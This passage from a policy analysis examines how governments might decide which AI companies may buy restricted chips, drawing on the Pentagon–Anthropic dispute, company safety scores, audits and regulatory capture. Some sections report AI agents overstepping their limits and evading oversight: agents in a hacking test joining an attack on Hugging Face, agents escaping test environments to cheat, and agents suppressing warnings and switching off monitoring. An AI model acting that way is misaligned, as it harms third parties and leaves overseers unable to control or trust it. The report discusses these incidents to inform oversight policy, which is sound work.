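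Anthropic had pointed out that it cannot turn Claude off remotely. Katsas replied that the Pentagon would need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour through training. This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memo because it does not depend on a back door that nobody has found. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on this reading the Pentagon could designate almost any developer whose restrictions it disliked.

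The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the lack of an earlier hearing had done no harm, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply and confirmed the designation on 3 June. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

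Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts because Congress had listed it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

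The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because "any person" covers far more people than "an adversary". Their views on free speech are harder to reconcile, because Lin and Katsas considered the same memo and the same week of events but reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted. Lin has the stronger case on the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The evidence is more evenly balanced on the narrower decision that Katsas reviewed, to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Officials might well have made that decision even if Amodei had never spoken to a journalist.

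On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, citing its reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

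### One refusal, two judgements

Catholic theologians told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Former security officials, including a former head of the CIA, also supported the company. Hegseth had called the same refusal "arrogance and betrayal". The Pentagon itself was divided, since its security agency had cleared Anthropic while the limits were in force. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth told the company at the February meeting that its concerns were "understandable".

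Both sides can appeal to democratic principles. Amodei argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, and he wanted firm limits on how governments use it. Hegseth replied that the American people and their commander-in-chief should control the armed forces, and that nobody had elected the executives of a technology company.

Whether Anthropic passed an eligibility test would depend on which meaning of "ethical" an official chose. Its limit on surveillance would count in its favour under a human rights test, such as the US guidelines of January 2025, which would have required data centre operators to prevent the use of their chips for arbitrary surveillance. A regulator worried about catastrophe might also approve of a company that kept an unreliable model out of autonomous weapons. Anthropic would do well on a test of honesty too, because it stated its limits openly, but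 it would fail a test of loyalty to the government's aims. If a chip law required only that buyers be "responsible", an official could therefore approve or refuse Anthropic on the same facts.

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. One of its examples of biased AI was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and America's founders. The order applies only to federal agencies' purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It sets two conditions, which it calls the Unbiased AI Principles.

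- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and admits uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

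In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to turn these principles into contract terms and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. A vendor must at least supply its acceptable use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies that want more detail can ask how the company trained the model, what standing instructions it gives the model and how the model did in tests for bias. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

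An agency could partly test a model's truthfulness by asking it 1,000 factual questions with well-established answers and counting its mistakes. Neutrality is much harder to test because two honest testers may disagree about whether an answer on abortion or immigration is balanced. The order largely avoids this problem by letting vendors comply through disclosure. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to follow a written constitution that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. An official might call those values ideological, but the company could reply that it has published them.

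Disclosure is easier to judge consistently than neutrality, but a company can be open about a strong bias. The order also names only ideas associated with the left. The text would tell an official to look for answers slanted towards diversity programmes, but the official would have to decide without its help whether a slant the other way was a violation.

There appear to be no public reports of an agency ending a contract under these terms. When Trump called Anthropic "woke" and told every agency to drop it, he did not mention the order, identify a biased answer or give the company time to correct one. The government already had a fairly careful procedure for judging a model's values, but it did not protect Anthropic when the president accused the company of having the wrong ones.

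### From contracts to chip licences

The government has more freedom when it buys something than when it regulates what others buy. It can choose a chatbot that gives its staff neutral answers, just as it can choose the wording of its own leaflets. But it generally cannot use a benefit to control what the recipient says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide what the money was spent on but could not require the groups to profess a belief as a condition of receiving it.

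A chip licence is further from an ordinary purchase than either the AIDS grants or a Pentagon contract. The government would only be blocking a sale between others, without spending money or using a product itself. If it gave licences only to companies whose models were ideologically neutral, it would influence the answers those companies gave to all their customers. An American company would have a strong case against such a condition, although courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the output of AI models.

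Lin's ruling supports the same conclusion. Courts give the government extra leeway when it disciplines an employee or drops a contractor over something they said. Lin refused to apply that lenient test because the ban on Anthropic went far beyond the government's own contracts and was an exercise of "sovereign power". Refusing a chip licence would also be an exercise of sovereign power.

Lin also cited a 1971 Supreme Court case about a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and bar others from selling them alcohol. The Court decided that a person named in this way had a right to due process. A public list of AI companies to which nobody may sell chips would similarly combine a damaging label with a ban on sales. An American company on the list could argue that it should have had a chance to respond before being listed.

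These protections have large gaps. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and export law rules out most ordinary court review.

Free speech law may also fail to protect a refusal to sell. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), published soon after the designation, argued that refusing to supply a product for some purpose is generally not speech, even if the company acts on principle and explains its principles in public. Dorf made an exception for companies that object to creating custom-made expression.

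Congress could let a chip regulator set any licence condition that served national security, and the regulator could require every licensed company to offer its models to the government for all lawful uses. An American developer that refused to let the police use its models for mass surveillance could then lose its licence. If the developer had criticised the government, it could claim retaliation, but the regulator could reply, as the Pentagon did, that it was enforcing an essential condition. Michael made Anthropic's case easier by putting his complaints about the press in writing. A more careful official would mention only the broken condition, and the developer would struggle to prove that the regulator had another motive.

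The developer's best protection would therefore be in the chip law. Congress could list the dangers that justify refusing a licence and state that declining to work for the government is not one of them. It could also forbid officials to consider a company's political opinions or its criticism of public policy. A company that hid a stolen model or lied to an inspector could still lose its chips.

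## Scoring AI companies on their safety commitments

If a chip law listed the dangers that justify refusing a licence, officials would still have to find out how well each company guards against them. Egan and Heim proposed checking safety practices at the point of sale but did not settle how to measure them. Researchers have since scored AI companies on whether they kept their promises to the White House, what their safety frameworks commit them to, and their overall conduct. The researchers designed these scores to inform the public and press companies to improve, not to decide who may buy chips.

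### Three sets of scores

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. One is whether the company has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its weights. The researchers counted every question equally and accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

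A company could therefore fail a question because it had done nothing or because it had not disclosed what it did. It could also pass a question that didn't apply to it. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

Safety frameworks are easier to compare because each company's promises are in one document. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading them from A to F on seven criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) marked 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. It gave each criterion a mark from 0 to 100% and a weight that reflected its importance, and it marked down vague phrases such as "may consider". The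 final score gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

Half the companies scored 18% or less, and a framework combining the best provision from every company would have scored only 54%. Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores partly reflect how new the field is, since they compared it with industries that have managed risks for decades.

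The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the three. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale dangers from AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

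| | White House promises | Safety frameworks | Overall conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What companies had published by the end of 2024 | The frameworks alone | Public documents and a survey, to June 2026 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 13% to 83% | 8% to 34% | F to C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% (2nd of 16) | 34% (1st of 12) | C+ (1st of 9) |
| OpenAI | 83% (1st) | 33% (2nd) | C (2nd) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% (3rd) | 20% (5th) | C (3rd) |
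| Meta | 67% (joint 5th) | 21% (4th) | D+ (4th) |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three scoring systems. But a licence depends on whether a company reaches a minimum score, and that result varies widely between the systems. If the minimum were 50%, OpenAI would pass easily on its White House promises, but it and every other company would fail on their frameworks.

### How often graders agree

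Two members of Wang's team independently answered all the questions and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. Two people awarding points at random, at the rate the team eventually did, would have agreed about half the time, so this shows real but limited agreement. The two members disagreed on about seven questions per company, which are worth 23 percentage points. The whole team discussed each of the 117 disagreements, settled on a final answer, and published its reasons.

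The published paper gives conflicting results for Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The text lists it among the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, while the table of results gives it 100%. Its overall score is 37% in one place and 47% in the other. Readers of a research paper can spot such a mistake and allow for it, but a company that lost access to chips because of one would need somebody with the power to correct it.

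Stelling and colleagues had one researcher mark three of the areas and another mark the fourth, and two more then reviewed all the marks. They revised the marks until few disagreements remained, but in describing the process they don't report how often they disagreed at first. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A regulator could not let an organisation that had advised one applicant mark all of them.

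The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. If buying restricted chips required a C+, which starts at 2.3, OpenAI would have failed by 0.02 points with its average of 2.28. The institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its tables but as a C+ in one sentence.

### How the weights change who passes

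Wang and colleagues' results for IBM show how much depends on the weights.

| Promise | Questions | Passed by IBM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangers | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 6 | 86% |
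| Research on risks to society | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 67% |

If every question counts equally, IBM scores 16 ÷ 30, or 53%. If every promise counts equally, its score is the average of the last column, which is 44%. With a pass mark of 50%, IBM would qualify for chips under the first method but not the second. IBM did well on public reporting, which supplies almost a quarter of the questions but only one of the eight promises. Switching from the first method to the second would also lower Nvidia's score from 50% to 42% and Salesforce's from 50% to 44%.

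Both methods are reasonable, and a regulator might well prefer a third. If it cared only about catastrophes, it could count only the six questions on testing models and protecting model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic would each pass five of the six, and Google and Microsoft would barely qualify with three. Amazon and Meta, which both scored 67% overall, would fail with two. Companies could work out in advance which weighting suited them, so they would have a strong incentive to lobby over the formula, and the public would find that lobbying hard to follow.

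Some indicators also measure opinions. The Future of Life Institute considers whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and its position on AI safety laws. A campaigning group can reward companies that share its views, but a US government agency that did so with chip licences would face the free speech objections that Anthropic raised against the Pentagon. The institute's experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" a few months after the Pentagon excluded the company for limiting military use.

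### Publishing a framework, following it and being safe

A company can publish a strong framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Their scores would not reflect this, because they cover only what a company has promised.

A company can also follow its framework and still be dangerous. It might set the threshold for extra precautions so high that a model could help someone build a weapon before reaching it. Stelling and colleagues would give such a company credit for having a threshold, since they check whether a framework describes a process and not whether the process works. A careful company could also score poorly because it writes little down.

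A test based on published promises would affect Chinese companies in particular. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute told its experts that this may partly reflect a system in which Chinese developers follow government rules and standards instead of making voluntary promises. Such a test would therefore reward the American way of regulating AI as well as good conduct.

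Researchers can sometimes measure safety directly. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested how much it would cost an attacker to make each of four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Google ranks well above xAI in every area the Future of Life Institute scores, but the safeguards on both companies' models were cheap to break.

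A test result in dollars is much easier to defend than a grade for good governance. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and the company can fix the weakness and ask for a retest. But the result covers only one kind of danger in one version of a model, and developers release new versions every few months. It also does not show whether someone could steal the model or whether the model would cause harm without being asked.

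### Duties that officials can check

Recent laws have turned some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

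The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Their developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also has deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These laws contain several conditions that a chip regulator could borrow and a clerk could check, such as whether a company has a framework and when it filed an incident report. Checking whether the framework covers the required topics takes more expertise but little inside information. But these conditions would suit only the companies the laws were written for. SB 53 requires a framework only from developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.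 A hospital that buys 50 chips to run someone else's model has no reason to write a plan for preventing AI from escaping human control.

Deciding whether a company has broken its own framework is much harder. SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for this, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. A regulator can prove that a company broke a promise that it "will" pause training when a test shows a certain danger, but a statement that it "may consider" pausing is almost impossible to violate.

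The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have already weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A chip law that required companies only to keep their own promises would speed up this weakening, because a company that broke a promise could lose access to restricted chips. The EU's method avoids part of the problem by specifying what a safety framework must contain.

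Another weakness is that outsiders usually have to take a company's word for what it does. Illinois has addressed this with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and which is modelled on the laws of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois law adds a requirement for an annual independent audit of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

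### What an auditor would need

Some of the most important evidence cannot safely be made public. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might help thieves if it fully described how it protects its model weights. The Future of Life Institute did not try to assess such protections because companies seldom disclose them. An auditor could inspect them in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

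The institute's experts found that almost no company gets an independent review of its own safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, which gives the testers a reason not to offend the companies. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate a serious failure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to work at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

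The investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unedited records of what individual agents had done and reasoned, and it twice invited them back when they needed more. But OpenAI also decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and the scope left out its earlier incidents and its plans for preventing another one. METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it called "often-unreliable".

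OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the published report, but METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis. It also said that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its findings.

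These were generous terms for a voluntary investigation, but a chip regulator should not rely on an auditor that the buyer can keep out. American air-crash investigators can demand evidence, and they publish their findings without the airline's permission. An auditor of AI companies would need similar powers to obtain safety test results, records of who approved a model and logs of how staff use it. It would also need to interview staff without their managers present. According to The Decoder, METR has itself called for companies to log cases of AI agents misbehaving and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

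Non-profits such as METR know how to test a model but have few staff. Large accounting firms have plenty of staff and long experience of checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but they would have to hire people who can tell whether a safety test was any good. Government inspectors could have the strongest legal powers, though they might come under pressure to favour companies the government likes. A regulator could use all three by keeping a list of approved auditors and assigning one to each company. If large chip buyers paid a fee into a common fund, no auditor would depend for its next contract on the company it was judging.

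The regulator would also have to decide how certain the auditor must be. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they make fairly light checks and report that they found nothing to suggest the company's account is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the account is right. Proposals for auditing AI companies go further, with a top level of continuous checks designed to catch a company that is deceiving its auditors. The higher levels are more expensive and intrusive, so it would make sense to keep them for the developers of the most capable models.

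### OpenAI's break-in as evidence

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Its experts had ranked OpenAI first of the nine companies for assessing risks, mainly because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. They had also criticised OpenAI because outsiders largely did not examine its models during internal use. The attack began in an internal test, so this weakness was relevant, but a reader who looked only at the grade would have missed it.

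FAR.AI's test would not have given a warning either. OpenAI was running several models when the attack happened, including GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards FAR.AI found strong. FAR.AI had tested whether a person could make the model help with an attack, not whether agents would start one by themselves.

One failure does not prove that OpenAI is less safe than its competitors. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat. A regulator that punished only the company with the most famous incident would treat similar buyers differently.

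An incident should lead to an inspection, and perhaps to a limit on new chips until the company has fixed the cause. It should not automatically lead to a refusal, because that would encourage companies to hide incidents. The US Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, revoked no registrations in 2024, although registered laboratories had reported dozens of releases. The company's response is better evidence of its character than the incident itself. If it promises a repair and then has a second failure of the same kind, that should count heavily against it.

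On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

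An allegation should count for very little by itself. A lawsuit, like the arrests in Schware's case, shows little more than suspicion. If filing one were enough to stop a company from buying restricted chips, any state attorney general could block a company he or she disliked.

But a regulator can use a complaint to decide what to investigate. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. A chip regulator could ask OpenAI for both lists and compare them without waiting for a trial. Even if the larger number is right, OpenAI may have an innocent explanation, such as that it published only the serious cases and said so. It would not have that excuse if it had presented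 the 27 as a complete count.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's statements about itself. According to Boone, the company reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress warnings and switch off monitoring. A regulator can treat this as established and ask for proof that OpenAI has fixed the problem, but should also give the company some credit for disclosing it.

A final judgment deserves much more weight because a judge will have heard both sides, but the regulator would have to read what the court found. A finding that OpenAI deceived the public would bear directly on whether officials could trust its reports. A finding of public nuisance might show only that its precautions were inadequate, which it could correct. A settlement without any admission would produce no finding, although OpenAI might accept new duties that an inspector could check.

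The regulator should also avoid adding a penalty far larger than the court's. California wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a judge counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. The judge might count many more, perhaps by treating each misleading statement as a separate one, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Still, losing access to new chips could put a leading developer out of business. A judgment may also take years, and by then OpenAI could have different managers and test its agents differently, so officials would have to ask whether the company is responsible now, as they do with government contractors.

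## Comparing the cases: who decides, who benefits and who can appeal

The eight cases differ widely in what a company must show to be eligible, who judges it and what it can do about a refusal. The table describes the trusted-buyer guidelines as BIS wrote them and Norway's system as it worked before the pause of November 2025. For human rights, it covers only the US Entity List, because each EU country handles its own licences.

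| Case | Standard | Evidence | Who decides | Published reasons | Appeal | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trusted-buyer guidelines, 2025 | 19 clauses, mostly on security and ownership | Inventories, certificates, the buyer's plans | Committee of government departments | No | None for the buyer | Ordinary licences |
| US chip rules, 2026 | Location, head office, chip performance | Public records, seller's certificates, laboratory tests | BIS | No | No ordinary court review | New owner or location |
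| Entity List (human rights) | Acts against US interests | "Specific and articulable facts" | Committee of government departments | Brief | Request to the same committee | Unanimous vote, unpublished criteria |
| Character tests | "Fit and proper", "good moral character", "responsible" | Convictions, debts, dismissals, past contracts | Regulator, examiners or contracting official | Mostly to the applicant only | Tribunal or court | Evidence of reform |
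| Drug and pathogen registration | "Public interest" factors or a fixed list | Records checks, inspections | DEA, or health and agriculture departments | For contested DEA cases | Yes | Plan to correct the problem |
| Norway's fund | "Unacceptable risk" of serious wrongdoing | News, complaints, investigations | Council recommends, central bank decides | Yes | None, but a chance to comment | Yearly review |
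| Pentagon and Anthropic | Supply-chain risk | Four-page memo | Secretary of War | Sent to the company afterwards | Federal courts | At the Secretary's discretion |
| Safety scores | Promises, frameworks, conduct | Company documents, surveys | Researchers and outside experts | Partly | None | Next edition |

In most of these systems, officials look for recorded events, such as a conviction, a United Nations finding or a gap in an inventory. Disputes were hardest to settle when the judges had to predict what a company would do, as with a telephone company's human rights plan or the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude.

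A precise standard does not guarantee a fair procedure. "Fit and proper" is one of the vaguest phrases in the table, but a British finance manager who fails the test gets written reasons and can appeal to an independent tribunal. The chip rules of 2026 contain exact numbers, yet a refused buyer gets almost no protection. The difference has more to do with who the applicants are than with how precise the standard is. Courts and legislatures have given the strongest rights to people and companies at home, while export law mostly affects foreigners, who cannot vote. A legislature that extended chip controls to domestic buyers would have to choose between giving them those stronger rights and giving them only the limited protection found in export law.

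A company can appeal a refusal, but someone who thinks officials have approved a dangerous company has no similar procedure. An official who wants to avoid an appeal therefore has a reason to approve a large company with good lawyers. This is a weakness in any system vulnerable to regulatory capture, because a regulator can favour a company by approving it too easily as well as by refusing its rivals.

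### Why an industry might want to be regulated

Modern writing on regulatory capture usually starts from Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, and that officials run that regulation mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can help companies by paying them, keeping out new competitors, hindering substitutes for their products or fixing prices. Companies often prefer barriers against competitors over cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share. For example, limits on oil imports cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler thought the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

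He gave two examples of regulators keeping new companies out of an industry. The board that licensed American airlines had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. The federal agency that insures bank deposits had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%. Voters put up with this because each voter loses only a little and would need time to learn why, while the established companies have a great deal to gain.

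Barriers work only where a government can enforce them. Stigler thought it would be hopeless to restrict the supply of domestic servants, but advanced chips are close to the opposite case because their supply is concentrated. That concentration attracts safety campaigners, and it would be equally useful to a company that wanted to keep out rivals.

Larger companies do not always have more political influence. When officials first divided the oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest got 3.8%. Small AI companies might win similar concessions if there were enough of them to matter to politicians.

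### The evidence from licensed occupations

Occupational licences closely parallel an eligibility test, because nobody may enter the trade without a licence. Stigler examined when American states began to license lawyers, dentists, embalmers, beauticians and others. He reasoned that if licensing served the people already in a trade, states should have licensed it earlier where it had more members and where they lived in cities and could organise easily.

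Larger occupations tended to get licences earlier, but Stigler himself called the findings "not robust". In a later assessment of his article, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese add that the same pattern would appear if states had acted in the public interest. A state with many dentists also has many patients who cannot judge a dentist's skill, so it has more reason to check.

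Carrigan and Coglianese also note that Congress removed many barriers to entry in airlines and trucking within a decade of Stigler's article, and that companies have often fought new regulation and lost. Capture is therefore a risk to look for, but it is not inevitable. A chip regulator would face the reverse of Stigler's difficulty, because a test that kept out careless start-ups would look much like one that protected large laboratories. Outsiders could tell the two apart by comparing applicants of different sizes with similar security records, but only if the regulator published its decisions.

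### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), defined capture as an outcome that is against the public interest and caused by industry influence. This excludes bad rules that officials wrote without help from companies, as well as lobbying for good rules. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with specialists in government, universities and campaign groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

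Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). Several specialists worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were becoming the starting point for regulation, a form of agenda-setting that would matter a great deal for chip rules. A former congressional staff member thought large companies might like the law to require what they already do, because they would pay little extra and their competitors would have to catch up.

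Most interviewees, however, feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet found a way to make money. That is no longer a good reason, since Anthropic said it stood to lose billions in revenue in its dispute with the Pentagon. The other thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars, which is more persuasive for the few companies at the frontier than for a smaller company that needs 500 chips. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviewees were a small, non-random group, and they spoke before the government proposed to choose among chip buyers worldwide.

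Companies have spent much more on influence since then. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Anthropic spent $3.1 million that year, more than four times its 2024 total, and OpenAI spent nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Anthropic passed its 2025 total in the first half of 2026, and export controls were among its main lobbying subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology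 company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That is 24 times what the three companies in POGO's count spent on lobbying in the third quarter.

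These sums measure how much effort the companies put into lobbying, not whether it worked. The companies also want different things, and some favour more oversight. Some of the lobbying is defensive. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took the company's models offline and led to urgent negotiations. But the figures show that any committee drafting an eligibility test would hear constantly from the companies it planned to judge, and much less often from anyone else.

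Officials would also need those companies' help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources and officials know less than the companies do. All of this is true of AI. Pressure could also come from outside the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might use an AI regulator to protect themselves from automation. A film studios' association, for example, could lobby for a definition of "ethical" that excludes every company making video generators.

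### Shortage and the value of a rival's refusal

An ordinary licence helps existing companies by reducing competition for customers. When chips are scarce, refusing one company also leaves more chips for the others. Suppose ten companies each want 20,000 chips, but the factories can make only 100,000 and the seller divides them equally, so each company gets 10,000. If a regulator refuses two of the ten, the other eight get 12,500 each, or 25% more. If it refuses five, the other five get the full 20,000 each. This second benefit disappears once supply catches up with demand.

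Companies took sides over the GAIN AI Act, a bill that the US Congress considered in 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling to China and other countries of concern. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* says the bill was meant to stop American customers from waiting in line behind China's technology giants. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported it and Nvidia opposed it, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025), a market-news report, adds that the supporters liked a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a licence.

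Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve other countries, as Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* reports. White House adviser David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate still included it in its version of that year's defence bill, but Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* notes that the House version did not. BIS adopted a similar idea in its January 2026 rule on sales to China.

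Everyone's position matched their commercial interest. Large American buyers wanted priority for American buyers, and the seller wanted to choose its own customers. They could still be sincere. Anthropic, for example, also had security reasons for limiting sales to China. But a regulator should not treat a company's support for a strict test as evidence that either the test or the company is good.

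### The same bill for a large laboratory and a start-up

A test can favour large companies even if nobody lobbies for that result. If passing it costs every buyer $5 million a year for auditors, lawyers and security staff, and chips cost $40,000 each, then each buyer spends the price of 125 chips a year on the test, however many chips it buys.

| | Large laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for chips and compliance | $5 billion | $20 million |
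| Chips without the test | 125,000 | 500 |
| Chips with the test | 124,875 | 375 |
| Reduction | 0.1% | 25% |

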